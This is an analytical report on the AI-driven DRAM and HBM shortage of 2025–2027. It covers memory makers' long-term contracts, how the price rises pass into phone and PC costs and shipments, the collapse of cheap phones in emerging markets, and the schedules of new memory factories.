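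SK hynix also says that its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes volume still under discussion as well as volume customers have signed for (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*). Its signed contracts cover over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The company plans to keep a similar share under contract in later years and to use the rest flexibly as the market changes.

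### Do customers pay for the factories?

Customers have promised Micron $22 billion, about $18 billion of it in cash. Micron doesn't need this cash to build its new factories, even though it equals two-thirds of the $27 billion the company expected to invest in its 2026 financial year. Micron had $18.3 billion of free cash flow in a single quarter that spring, and it intends to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time. SK hynix plans to give its shareholders about 100 trillion won in 2026.

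Micron will return the deposits, mostly in the second half of each agreement. Fortune (2026) reports that a customer that abandons its contract doesn't get the money back, so the deposits work mainly as security. A maker can then approve a factory that will take years to build, knowing that customers must buy part of its output. Mehrotra said the agreements made Micron more confident about its investment. Micron also has a multiyear agreement with ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers.

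SK hynix told investors in October that it would put up the buildings of its new factories earlier, but fit out their clean rooms in stages and install equipment according to demand (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). A building without machines costs much less than a finished factory, so the company can stop halfway if orders weaken. The contracts therefore don't guarantee that the planned factories will run at full capacity.

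### What happens to everyone else

Contracts protect the companies that sign them by moving the risk of a shortfall to those that don't. Suppose the industry makes 100 units of memory and has promised 60 of them to contract customers, which leaves 40 for everyone else. A power failure or a shift of wafers to HBM then cuts output by 5 units. If makers deliver the full 60, the open market gets 35 units instead of 40, so a 5% loss of total output has become a 12.5% loss for buyers without contracts. In general:

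loss on the open market = loss of total output ÷ (1 − share under contract)

| Share of output under contract | Loss for other buyers when output falls 5% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 16.7% |

The effect on the price is larger still. If the elasticities of supply and demand add up to 0.2, a 5% shortfall spread over the whole market raises the price by 29%, while a 12.5% shortfall on the open market raises the price there by 95%.

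Long-term contracts change less than they appear to, because cloud providers would probably have outbid everyone else for scarce memory anyway. But a company that buys on the open market can buy less when the price doubles, while a customer with a take-or-pay contract must pay for its share whether or not it takes the chips, so it has little reason to cut back.

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are on course to have about half of the world's DRAM output under long-term contract. This estimate multiplies each maker's share of DRAM revenue by the share it has committed or plans to commit to contracts (65% for Samsung and 50% each for SK hynix and Micron), though the makers' figures mix capacity with revenue. TrendForce similarly estimates that price ceilings cover nearly half of the volume customers buy. Small buyers must compete for the other half with phone companies and cloud providers, which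 negotiate for it every quarter.

By the same arithmetic, open-market prices fall faster in a glut. If output rises by 5 units and contract customers don't want more than their 60, all 5 go to the open market, increasing its supply by 12.5%. At the same elasticities, the price there drops by 45%, compared with 22% if every buyer shared the increase. Bank of America argues, according to 박, that long-term agreements will make memory prices less volatile. That may be true of the average price makers receive, but buyers without contracts should expect bigger swings.

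### A steadier industry or another round of over-ordering

Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, suggested that boom and bust was giving way, for now, to a business that runs on contracts. SK hynix made a similar argument to investors in July, saying that the chance of oversupply is limited because it adds capacity based on confirmed demand. In earlier booms, memory makers guessed how much to build from prices and from orders that customers could cancel.

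Customers exaggerate their needs when they can make requests for free. SK hynix says customers have requested more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. If every buyer expects to get half of what it asks for, a buyer that needs 100 units has good reason to ask for 200, and the maker then sees twice the real demand. Inflated orders preceded the slump of 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's letters of intent are also a weak measure of demand, because OpenAI can sign them without paying for any wafers.

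A take-or-pay contract with a deposit makes it expensive for a customer to exaggerate how much memory it needs. S&P Global reports that Micron's agreements guarantee it at least $100 billion in legally enforceable revenue. The $22 billion in deposits and related commitments equals 22% of that minimum. A customer that walked away and bought its memory elsewhere would lose its deposit, so, lawsuits aside, it would gain only if the market price fell more than 22% below the contract's floor price. The deterrent grows over time because the customer's remaining purchases shrink before its deposit does. If it buys equal amounts each year and gets the deposit back evenly over the second half of the term, the deposit equals 44% of its remaining purchases from the halfway point on.

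Micron hasn't published the floor prices, but it says they would earn a gross margin well above its best quarter in any past cycle. Its gross margin that spring was about 85%, so its costs were about 15% of the price. If the floor secured a 70% margin, it would be about half of the spring price. Customers would then gain by walking away only if prices fell by about 61% early in the term, or 72% later. Prices fell by about half in most past slumps, so the contracts could probably survive an ordinary one, although the fall in 1995 and 1996 exceeded 60%.

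The next slump may be worse than an ordinary one because prices have much further to fall. DDR5 contract prices would have to drop 82% from their September 2026 level just to return to where they were in October 2025, when the shortage had already begun.

The customers are also likely to get into trouble at the same time, because nearly all of Micron's four very large customers and Samsung's five big data center customers depend on continued growth in AI spending. Investors also worry about circular financing, in which companies such as Nvidia fund data centers that then buy their chips. SK hynix rejected this worry in July, describing the leasing of data centers as a way for big technology companies to earn money from what they have already built (박 and 권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"*). If AI spending fell sharply, a memory maker would have to choose between suing its most important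 customers and giving them easier terms.

A customer with too much memory in 2029 could ask for easier terms, for example to take deliveries later or swap them for newer products. Memory makers would probably agree, since the shortage let them reopen their own HBM contracts in late 2025. Micron would keep some of the money it was promised, but it might have to wait for it, and its new factories would need other buyers in the meantime.

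## What happened to phones, computers and other devices

The memory price increases of late 2025 reached phone and PC makers within months, through their quarterly contracts, and reached their customers later. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) estimated that makers shipped 255.3 million phones in the third quarter, 22% fewer than a year earlier and the steepest quarterly fall on record. PC shipments fell 20.1% to 62.7 million, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). Shipments are deliveries to shops and distributors, so they can be higher or lower than the number of devices people buy.

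### From the price of a chip to the cost of a device

The bill of materials is the total cost of the parts in a device. If memory makes up a share *s* of it, memory's price rises to *k* times its old level and the other parts cost the same, then:

rise in parts cost = s × (k − 1)

HP's finance chief, Karen Parkhill, said early in 2026 that memory and storage had made up roughly 15–18% of the bill of materials for HP's PCs and would make up about 35% for the year, according to Engadget's *HP says RAM now accounts for more than a third*. The headline attributes the whole increase to RAM, but Parkhill's figure covers NAND storage as well as DRAM.

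The two shares are enough to calculate how much HP's costs rose:

memory cost multiple = [new share ÷ (1 − new share)] × [(1 − old share) ÷ old share]

total cost multiple = (1 − old share) ÷ (1 − new share)

If memory previously made up 16.5% of HP's parts costs, it cost HP about 2.7 times as much as before, and all the parts together cost about 28% more. With an old share of 15%, memory cost 3.1 times as much and the total rose 31%. With 18%, the figures are 2.5 times and 26%. At the 16.5% share, a PC that had $400 of parts, including $66 of memory, would now have $514 of parts, including $180 of memory. If HP also put less memory in each machine, the price per gigabyte rose by more than the memory cost per PC.

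Alspach (2026), in *HP Expects 'Slower Rate' Of Memory Cost Increases From Now On*, reported in August that Parkhill expected memory's share of HP's parts costs to keep growing, though memory costs would rise more slowly than before. In November Ehsan (2026), in *HP Earnings*, put the share at 40%, up from 15% a year earlier. If the other parts cost the same as before, memory would have cost 3.8 times as much and all the parts together 42% more. The contract price of a DDR5 chip rose more, 5.5-fold between October 2025 and September 2026, so HP was probably still benefiting from older stock and earlier contracts.

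Memory makes up a much larger share of the cost of cheap phones. IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (August 2026) put it at over 65% of the bill of materials for low-end phones, after memory costs had risen nearly 300% in a year. That implies that memory was about 32% of the cost before the rise, and that the parts of a cheap phone now cost nearly twice as much. The table applies the formula to three devices and assumes a 10% memory share for an expensive device.

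| Device | Memory's old share of parts cost | Parts cost if memory costs 2.7 times as much | If memory costs 4 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive device | 10% | +17% | +30% |
| HP's average PC | 16.5% | +28% | +50% |
| Cheap phone | 32% | +54% | +96% |

Old stock delays price rises for devices, as it did for memory modules. In December 2026 IDC advised people to buy a laptop during the holidays, when some laptops with 16 gigabytes of RAM were still on sale for under $500 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). At September's contract price, the eight DDR5 chips in 16 gigabytes would cost $384 alone. Nobody could build such a laptop from chips bought at that price and sell it for $500, so its memory must come from older stock or a cheaper contract.

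### The manufacturer's options

Suppose HP sold the PC in the example to shops for $460, which left $60 after the $400 of parts to cover assembly, shipping and profit. When the parts cost $514, HP can raise the price 25%, to $574, and keep the same $60. It can halve the memory, which brings the parts down to $424, and charge $484. It can keep the price and specification the same and lose $54 on every machine before assembly and shipping, or it can stop making the model.

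When memory is rationed, the last option is more attractive than it looks. A company that can't get all the memory it wants earns the most by using it in the products with the highest profit per gigabyte, which are rarely the cheapest ones.

HP mostly raised prices and sold more expensive machines, but it also gave up some profit. In the quarter to October 31, 2026, its PC division's revenue rose 14% to $11.8 billion while unit sales fell 29%, according to Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026). Revenue per PC therefore rose about 61%, far more than parts costs can explain, so much of the increase must reflect a shift towards business customers and better-equipped models. Revenue from businesses grew 23%, while revenue from households fell 7%.

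The operating margin of HP's PC division fell from 5.8% to 3.0%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026). The division's operating profit therefore fell by about 41%, and its profit per PC by about 17%, despite the higher prices. Samsung's phone and television division lost 0.8 trillion won in the third quarter, according to Hetzscholdt.

Other companies have reduced the amount of memory in their devices. According to IDC analysis in iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*, a phone that had 12 gigabytes of RAM and 256 of storage might be sold a year later, at the same price, with 8 and 128. This saves less than one might expect. At Counterpoint's average DRAM price for the third quarter of 2026, $1.90 per gigabit, 8 gigabytes cost about $122. A year earlier, at around 43 cents per gigabit, 12 gigabytes cost about $41. To spend the same on DRAM as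 before, the maker would have to cut the phone to 2.7 gigabytes, too little for a current Android phone to run well. (Phone makers don't pay exactly the average price, but LPDDR has risen about as much as the rest.)

IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026) reported Counterpoint's finding that phone companies had raised prices, reduced the memory in their phones, withdrawn low-margin models and concentrated on fewer products and countries.

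### Sales in 2026

Forecasters underestimated how much this would reduce sales. IDC forecast the following year-over-year changes for 2026 and 2027.

| Date of forecast | Phones, 2026 | Phones, 2027 | PCs, 2026 | PCs, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | | −2.4% | |
| December 2025 (scenarios) | −2.9% to −5.2% | | −4.9% | |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +1.9% | −11.3% | about flat |
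| May 2026 | −13.9% | | | |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | −2.9% | | |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | −12.6% | −13.9% | −11.2% |

Hetzscholdt lists the November and May figures for phones. Thurrott's *IDC Says Global Memory Shortage Could Tank PC and Smartphone Sales* reports the December 2025 scenarios and the earlier PC forecast. The February figures come from IDC (2026).

In December 2026 IDC forecast that phone makers would ship 1.09 billion phones in 2026 and 953 million in 2027, down from 1.27 billion in 2025, according to 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). The 2027 total would be the first below a billion since 2012. Compared with its August forecast, IDC added about 35 million phones to 2026 and cut 72 million from 2027. Part of this shift may come from makers building phones early. IDC had noted in October that several companies raised their production plans because they expected parts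 to be harder to get in 2027.

Global smartphone shipments fell 4.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Samsung and Apple Grew in Q1 2026 as Global Smartphone Shipments Decline* (Popal, Scarsella and colleagues, 2026). They fell 7.4% in the second quarter and 22% in the third. IDC's full-year forecast implies a fall of about 21% in the fourth quarter, to about 269 million phones.

Counterpoint agrees with IDC about 2026, putting the fall in phone shipments at 13.9%, but it expects a fall of only 6% in 2027. Forecasts for 2027 are very uncertain. The two firms' forecasts were about 7 percentage points apart at the end of 2026, and IDC's own forecast changed by almost 10 points between August and December.

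PC sales were more uneven, because companies bought early to avoid price rises. IDC found that PC makers and distributors had filled their warehouses in the first half of the year, which left them little reason to order in the third quarter. Shipments fell 3.8% in the second quarter and 20.1% in the third. Combining the two quarters removes most of the distortion and gives a fall of about 12%, close to IDC's forecast for the year. Counterpoint's *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026* (Kang, 2026) gives a similar fall of 21% for the third quarter and forecasts a 27% fall in the fourth.

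It is less clear whether makers sold fewer devices because people wouldn't pay or because there was too little memory to build more. In February 2026 Cristiano Amon, the chief executive of the phone chip company Qualcomm, said that the problem was availability as well as price, and that the supply of memory would determine the size of the phone market, China Daily (2026) reported. By autumn the evidence pointed more towards price. If phones had been scarce, shops would have bought all they could get, but Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3* reports that the research firm Omdia found distributors and retailers reluctant to restock before the holidays because more expensive phones tie up more of their money. A distributor with $1 million could stock about 2,200 phones at IDC's average price of $455 in 2025, but only about 1,700 at the 2026 average of $585.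 PC distributors were also worried about holding too many machines.

The fall in new phones doesn't mean that fewer people have one, because many people are keeping the phone they have and IDC's figures leave out refurbished phones. If every new phone replaces an old one, a fall from 1.27 billion new phones a year to 953 million means that a phone that used to last three years has to last four.

### Cheap phones and poorer countries

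Rising memory prices have affected the cheapest phones most. Makers shipped 173 million phones costing less than $100 in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, IDC found that shipments in this group were down almost 60%, and it expected a faster fall in the second half. Four gigabytes of DRAM, a common amount in such a phone, cost about $14 at the average price in late 2025 and $61 a year later. A maker that also has to pay for a screen, a battery and a processor cannot profitably sell the phone for $90. In February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026), in *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026*, called this segment "permanently uneconomical", which assumes that memory will never return to its old price. Past gluts are a reason to doubt that assumption, but makers that have closed a product line may be slow to reopen it.

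The group below $200 is shrinking almost as fast. Makers shipped 533 million such phones in 2025, and IDC now expects about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). That drop of about 353 million is larger than the 314 million IDC expects for the whole market, so shipments of phones above $200 would grow slightly. Some of the drop comes from price increases that move phones still on sale out of the group, such as a $180 phone that now costs $210.

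The loss of cheap phones also raises the average price, though the press often reports the increase as if every phone cost that much more. IDC expects the average to rise 28.7% in 2026 and 16.5% in 2027, from $455 to $682 in two years. If phones under $200 sold for an average of $130 in 2025, all other phones would have averaged about $690. With both prices unchanged, the shift in sales away from cheap phones would still raise the overall average to about $586 in 2027, which is more than half of the expected increase. The rest would be a price rise of about 16%, in line with the 10–30% that IDC expects from every major brand.

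Brands that sell expensive phones have done much better than the others. The table shows IDC's figures for the second quarter, Omdia's for the third, and Counterpoint's forecast for the year, which IT之家 reported in *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026). The firms count somewhat differently, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Brand | Q2 2026 (IDC) | Q3 2026 (Omdia) | Whole of 2026 (Counterpoint) |
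|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | +14.9% | flat | −1% |
| Samsung | +8.1% | −5% | −1% |
| Huawei | +19.9% | | +12% |
| Xiaomi | −26.4% | −29% | |
| OPPO | −17.1% | −39% | |
| vivo | −19.6% | | |
| All brands | −7.4% | −20% | −13.9% |

In the second quarter, Apple and Samsung shipped 12 million more phones than a year earlier, while all other makers combined shipped 34 million fewer. IDC's Francisco Jeronimo attributed the gap to the two companies' early supply deals and to memory's smaller share of the cost of their phones. Apple also gained from customers who bought an iPhone before its price went up, so some of those sales would otherwise have come in later quarters. Interest-free payment plans, common in the United States and Britain, also help sales. Spread over three years, the $130 rise in the average price adds less than $4 a month.

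Huawei grew by holding its prices steady in China while its Android rivals raised theirs. Counterpoint credits Huawei's position in the Chinese market, its use of domestic components and the progress of its chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, but expects Huawei to decline in 2027.

The second-quarter figures only weakly support analysts' frequent claim that small brands are hurt most. IDC's "others" category fell 13.1%, less than Xiaomi, OPPO or vivo, but it includes Huawei, whose growth hides the smaller companies' losses. Part of the large Chinese brands' decline was also deliberate. Xiaomi sold fewer cheap phones to protect its profits, which a small company that sells only cheap phones can't do. Counterpoint expects small and medium-sized makers to leave the market, and several contract manufacturers have already cut capacity after Android brands reduced their orders.

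Poorer countries depend on the phones that are disappearing. In February, IDC expected phone shipments to fall 12.9% worldwide, and Popal and Jeronimo forecast the largest regional decline, 20.6%, for the Middle East and Africa. By August, IDC expected shipments to emerging markets as a whole to fall by more than 20%. Phone prices in Indian shops rose 21% in 2026, the most of any country, compared with a worldwide average of 15%, according to Counterpoint figures that Hetzscholdt cites. In South Africa the prices of RAM and solid-state drives roughly doubled in the first half of the year.

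Smartphone shipments at first fell less in China than worldwide. In the third quarter they fell 15.4% in China and 22% worldwide, according to IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026). Phone purchases in China during the autumn Singles' Day sales were down 22% from a year earlier. IDC expects shipments to fall more in China than elsewhere in 2027, by 16.2%.

### Memory modules, consoles and graphics cards

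People who build or upgrade their own computers buy memory directly, so they pay almost the whole price rise. By November 2026, an index of DDR5 prices in Germany was at 607% of its July 2025 level, according to Hetzscholdt, and a 128-gigabyte kit in Tokyo's Akihabara electronics district had sold for 514,800 yen, or about 4,000 yen per gigabyte. *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (Asharq Al-Awsat, August 2026) describes a Hong Kong computer shop that pinned newspaper articles about the shortage next to its price list as an explanation for customers.

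These buyers also lost a supplier when Micron decided in December 2025 to close Crucial, a brand that had sold memory modules and solid-state drives to households for 29 years. Micron planned to stop shipping Crucial products to shops by the end of February 2026. Few other brands belong to companies that make memory chips, and the rest now wait for chips behind data centers.

On December 1, 2025, the British company Raspberry Pi, which makes cheap single-board computers for hobbyists, schools and industry, raised prices more for models with more memory. The Raspberry Pi 5 went from $50 to $55 with 2 gigabytes and from $120 to $145 with 16 gigabytes. The company also introduced a 1-gigabyte version for $45, so customers could choose between paying more and getting less memory.

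The American games company Valve planned to release its Steam Machine, a small PC for playing games on a television, in early 2026, but the memory shortage delayed it. Hetzscholdt reports that it launched at $1,049 and may become more expensive. The machine has 16 gigabytes of DDR5 and 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. At the average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026, those 24 gigabytes would cost about $365, more than a third of the retail price, not counting the solid-state drive. A year earlier, they would have cost about $83. These are rough estimates, since Valve's own costs depend on when and on what terms it bought its chips, but they make the high launch price unsurprising.

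Makers of game consoles have more room to absorb higher memory costs, because they earn much of their money from games and subscriptions. Sony cut the price of its PlayStation 5 by $100 for the Black Friday sales of November 2025, when memory prices were already rising steeply. Those consoles presumably contained memory that Sony had bought before the increases, so the seasonal discount is a poor guide to what it can afford once that stock runs out.

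Graphics cards for gaming need GDDR memory, which chip makers produce on the same lines as other DRAM. Hetzscholdt reports that Nvidia has rationed its GeForce cards and that shops sell them well above the list price. Nvidia has little financial reason to give gaming cards priority, since data centers brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, or 93%, in its most recent quarter. It earns far more from a gigabyte of memory used with a data center processor than from one on a gaming card, although the two often need different types.

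Cars were still largely unaffected in August 2026, when Asharq Al-Awsat described them as potentially next. Memory is a tiny part of a car's cost. If a $40,000 car contains $100 of memory (an invented figure) and that price rises fourfold, the car costs less than 1% more. A shortage is the greater danger, because a carmaker can't finish a car without the chips its electronics need. In the 2021 pandemic shortage, a lack of chips that cost a few dollars stopped entire assembly lines. Some car suppliers have signed three-year agreements with Micron, which should protect them from shortages. Makers of medical equipment face a similar risk with the older kinds of memory that the big chip makers are abandoning.

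### Tariffs, currencies and Windows

The memory shortage was one of several things that affected device sales in this period. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, which led companies and households to replace old PCs in 2025 and early 2026. Those customers won't need new ones for years. HP told analysts in November 2026 that this wave of upgrades was winding down (Alspach, 2026, *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*).

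IDC's November 2025 forecast gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the worst of the shortage. IDC already knew that fewer people would be buying PCs to replace Windows 10 machines, and it expected PC shipments to fall 2.4% in 2026. It now expects a 13.9% fall, so about 11.5 percentage points come from things it had not foreseen. IDC has also lowered its forecast for phones, which Windows doesn't affect, by about 13 points.

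Memory probably accounts for most of both gaps, but the method isn't exact. According to IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), the November forecasts already included some effect from memory, which makes the gaps a little too small. IDC also cited a weaker economy and disrupted shipping among the reasons for the third-quarter fall in PCs, and other components became more expensive, which would make the gaps too large.

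US tariffs can't explain the pattern of the decline. They raise prices for buyers in the United States, while sales have fallen most in Africa and the Middle East and among Chinese brands that sell few phones to Americans. HP's latest results benefited from a one-off tariff refund, which contributed $0.15 of its $0.83 in adjusted earnings per share. Without the refund, HP would have earned $0.68, 27% less than a year earlier.

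HP's revenue for the year to October 2026 rose 9.5%, or 7.8% at constant exchange rates, according to TechPowerUp's *HP Inc. Reports Fiscal 2026 Full Year and Fourth Quarter Results*. Exchange rates can matter far more to a buyer in a country with a weak currency. Memory makers sell in dollars, so if the local currency loses 10% of its value against the dollar, imported memory costs 11% more in that currency even when the dollar price stays the same.

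### Consumer inflation

A fourfold rise in the price of memory has little effect on a country's overall inflation rate, because households spend only a small part of their budgets on electronics. Phone sales worldwide were about $577 billion in 2025, according to IDC. Households worldwide spend more than $60 trillion a year, so phones are about 1% of that spending. If phones cost 15% more in shops, as Counterpoint estimates, that raises overall consumer prices by about 0.15%. Computers, consoles and televisions might add a similar amount, though businesses buy a large share of PCs.

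IDC's average phone price, up 28.7%, is the wrong figure to use here and would make this effect look almost twice as large. Statisticians who calculate inflation try to compare the same product over time. When cheap phones disappear from shops, the average price rises even if no individual phone costs more, so the index should count only the price increases on phones that people can still buy.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts the prices of phones and computers for changes in quality, including cuts in specification. If a $400 phone keeps its price but loses 4 gigabytes of memory, which the statisticians value at $60, the index would show a 15% price rise. These adjustments depend on estimates of what each feature is worth, and memory's value has risen so quickly that an estimate from early 2025 would be several times too low.

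When a company pays more for its staff's laptops, households bear the increase only if the company raises its own prices. Companies may be paying a large part of the total cost, since spending by HP's business customers grew 23% while spending by households fell.

An inflation rate is also an average across all households, and the shortage affects some far more than others. Someone in London who replaces a $1,000 phone every three years will hardly notice the shortage in their annual budget. Someone in Lagos or Patna who needs a first smartphone, and would have paid $90 for one in 2025, may have to pay 50% more, buy a used one or go without.

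## New memory factories and when they will relieve the shortage

Memory makers committed most of their new investment only after prices had risen. According to TrendForce, a new factory typically takes more than three years from the start of construction to its first wafer shipments. The firm expects little large-scale new supply before 2028. Most of the extra memory in 2027 will therefore come from plants approved before the shortage and from better use of existing factories.

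### From the decision to the first chips

A factory needs enough land, water and electricity, and securing them can take longer than construction. SK hynix chose Yongin, a city south of Seoul, for its next group of factories in 2019 but did not break ground on the first until February 24, 2025. The city had approved construction three days earlier, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Breaks Ground on Phase 1 Fab at Yongin Cluster*.

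The next step is to construct the building and its clean rooms, where the air is filtered to keep dust from ruining the chips. SK hynix plans to open the first of six clean rooms at Yongin in February 2027, two years after groundbreaking and three months ahead of its earlier schedule. The building will cost about 31 trillion won and its machines another 120 trillion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix invests $15.1B to build first fab plant*. The total is roughly 150 trillion won, or more than $100 billion.

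Engineers then install the machines and run test wafers, each of which takes months to process. Big customers also test samples before they order in volume, a step called qualification. This can be slow for HBM: Samsung announced its 12-layer HBM3E in February 2024 but, according to press reports, didn't pass Nvidia's tests until September 2025.

Even a qualified production line starts with low yields. TrendForce, citing Seoul Economic Daily, reports that Samsung's HBM4 yield was below 60% when mass production began in February 2026 and has since approached 80%. This improvement produces about a third more good stacks from the same number of wafers, without new buildings or machines.

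A factory built on an existing campus skips the first step. SK hynix decided in April 2024 to build M15X in Cheongju, next to a plant that was already adding equipment for through-silicon vias, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "M15X to Open by End of 2025"* (2024). Gizmochina's *sk hynix to fast track fab openings as memory demand spikes* (2026) reported that M15X would start making HBM in February 2026, 22 months after the decision. M15X could start production during the shortage only because SK hynix had committed the money about a year and a half before prices rose sharply.

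Samsung, like SK hynix, now puts up buildings early and equips them later, a strategy it calls "Shell First". The company moved the first clean-room work at its P5 factory from early 2027 to the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Hornbeck (2026), *Samsung speeds up construction of P5 cleanroom for HBM production*.

### More memory from existing factories

Moving a factory to a newer process doesn't require a new site or building, so a line can be running again within months. Samsung's move from its 1a node to 1c, for example, eventually increases the bits per wafer by about 70%.

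The extra output still takes time to arrive. Suppose (the durations are invented) that a 1a line makes 100 units of memory a month. It stops for three months while engineers change the machines, which loses 300 units. It then restarts at half its old yield and climbs steadily back to the old yield over nine months. Over those nine months it averages 75% of its old yield, so it makes 1.7 × 75, or about 128 units a month, and recovers about 248 of the lost units. The line is still about 50 units behind after a year and catches up in the thirteenth month. After that it makes 70 extra units every month.

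Memory makers convert a few production lines at a time, which spreads the gain over several years. Converting them all at once during a shortage would worsen it for most of a year.

Some of the gain also goes to HBM. TrendForce reports that Samsung is building a 1c line at P4, another factory in Pyeongtaek, for its latest HBM products. If HBM takes three times the wafer area per bit, a 1c wafer of HBM holds 57% as many bits as a 1a wafer of ordinary DRAM (1.7 ÷ 3).

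Memory makers have also turned to existing clean rooms. Samsung is using idle space at its Hwaseong campus for the last stages of DRAM production. Micron announced in January 2026 that it intended to buy a factory building in Tongluo, Taiwan, from PSMC for $1.8 billion, and it expected significant DRAM output there starting in the second half of 2027. That is less than two years after the announcement, about half the time a new plant usually takes.

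### The main projects

| Site | Maker | Cost | Public support | First output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | SK hynix | Over 20 trillion won | Tax credit | February 2026 |
| Yongin, South Korea (first factory) | SK hynix | About 150 trillion won | Tax credit | First clean room February 2027 |
| Boise, Idaho (first factory) | Micron | About $25 billion (2024 plan) | Federal grant and tax credit | First wafers mid-2027 |
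| P5, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Samsung | Over 60 trillion won | Tax credit | 2028 |
| Hiroshima, Japan | Micron | About 1.5 trillion yen | Up to 500 billion yen | Machines arrive from second half of 2028 |
| Clay, New York | Micron | About $100 billion over 20 years, for up to four factories | Federal grant and tax credit, state aid | 2030 |

SK hynix's date for Yongin is when a room will be ready for machines, while Micron's date for Idaho is when finished wafers will come out. In September 2025, Micron expected those wafers in the second half of 2027. Three months later, in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), it moved the date up to mid-2027 and said it planned to have a second Idaho factory operating by the end of 2028. The first wafers will be few and will still need packaging and qualification, so buyers are unlikely to notice any effect from Idaho before 2028.

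Micron's new building in Hiroshima will come later still. EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026) reported in November that Micron will move equipment in during the second half of 2028, so large volumes are unlikely before 2029.

According to Verdict's *Samsung pledges $310bn for semiconductors* (2025), Samsung postponed its P5 factory in 2024 because memory orders were weak, then revived it in November 2025. The delay contributed to the present shortage. Asia Business Daily's *Differentiation from Existing Plants* (2026) reports an industry estimate of 60 trillion won for P5's cost and says the factory will stack clean rooms on three levels instead of the usual two. Samsung then brought forward the start of a second P5 line from early 2027 to July 2026. Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*, a blog post that cites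 Seoul Economic Daily, puts the cost of the two lines at more than 160 trillion won.

The grants are smaller than the tax credits. In December 2024, the US government promised Micron up to about $6.2 billion for Idaho and New York, paid as the company reaches construction milestones. The federal tax credit is worth 35% of the investment in factories that companies start building by the end of 2026, which would be $8.75 billion on a $25 billion factory. South Korea gives large chip companies a 20% credit on equipment, which could come to 24 trillion won at Yongin's first factory. Japan has offered to cover about a third of the cost of the Hiroshima project.

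Micron hardly needs government support now. Its free cash flow in the quarter to September 3, 2026 was $33.2 billion, more than five times the federal grant. But the US and Japanese governments agreed to provide support before the boom, when memory makers were more cautious. It is hard to tell whether the support changed what they built, because high prices would have been reason enough to build from late 2025 on.

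More factories will follow these. SK hynix will spend 35.2 trillion won on a second Yongin factory, with construction starting in July 2027, and 19.1 trillion on another in Cheongju, according to w.media's *SK hynix invests US$ 38.1 billion in two new AI memory fabs*. Samsung has moved its first Yongin factory forward to 2029, though The Next Web's *Samsung pulls its first Yongin chip plant forward to 2029* notes that the company hasn't said whether it will make memory. South Korean officials want to double the country's memory capacity within five years, according to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific. That would require growth of about 15% a year, twice the 7.5% Counterpoint expected from the major makers in 2026 and 2027.

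### What holds building back

Clean-room space is the tightest limit, because makers added few buildings in the last slump. In November 2025, TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025) forecast that DRAM makers' capital spending would rise only 14% in 2026, to $61.3 billion, and would go mainly into better processes. Micron alone now expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second, and 鲍's *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%* reports that most of the increase will go into buildings. In March, the company had planned to spend more than $35 billion for the whole year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026).

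Chipmaking equipment is the next limit on expansion. In July, TrendForce's *Global Memory Supply-Demand Divergence* (2026) cited equipment as one reason new DRAM output was late. The newest DRAM processes use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes. Makers of AI processors want the same machines, so a memory company that decides to expand faster has to wait in line with them.

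Shortages of substrates and glass cloth limit factories' output but don't delay the factories themselves. A substrate is the small board that connects a chip to the rest of a device. It contains glass cloth that keeps it from warping as it heats up, and the Japanese company Nittobo makes most of the finest grade. Memory packages and AI processors both need such cloth. More wafers won't help buyers if manufacturers can't package the chips, though substrate and glass plants are much cheaper than a chip factory.

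### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Forecasters disagree by more than two years about when the shortage will end.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | What has to happen with AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, base case | November 2026 | DRAM prices level off in late 2027 and fall from early 2028 | US cloud providers keep buying in 2027, and growth in server shipments slows in 2028 |
| TrendForce, weaker case | November 2026 | DRAM prices fall from the fourth quarter of 2027 | Server makers cut orders and use up stock, and smaller AI cloud companies retrench |
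| Sigmaintell | September 2026 | Gap narrows in 2027, possible market decline in 2029 | New uses of AI change which memory customers need |
| Samsung | July 2026 | Shortage worsens in 2027 and lasts through 2028 | Trouble at smaller AI cloud companies doesn't spread |
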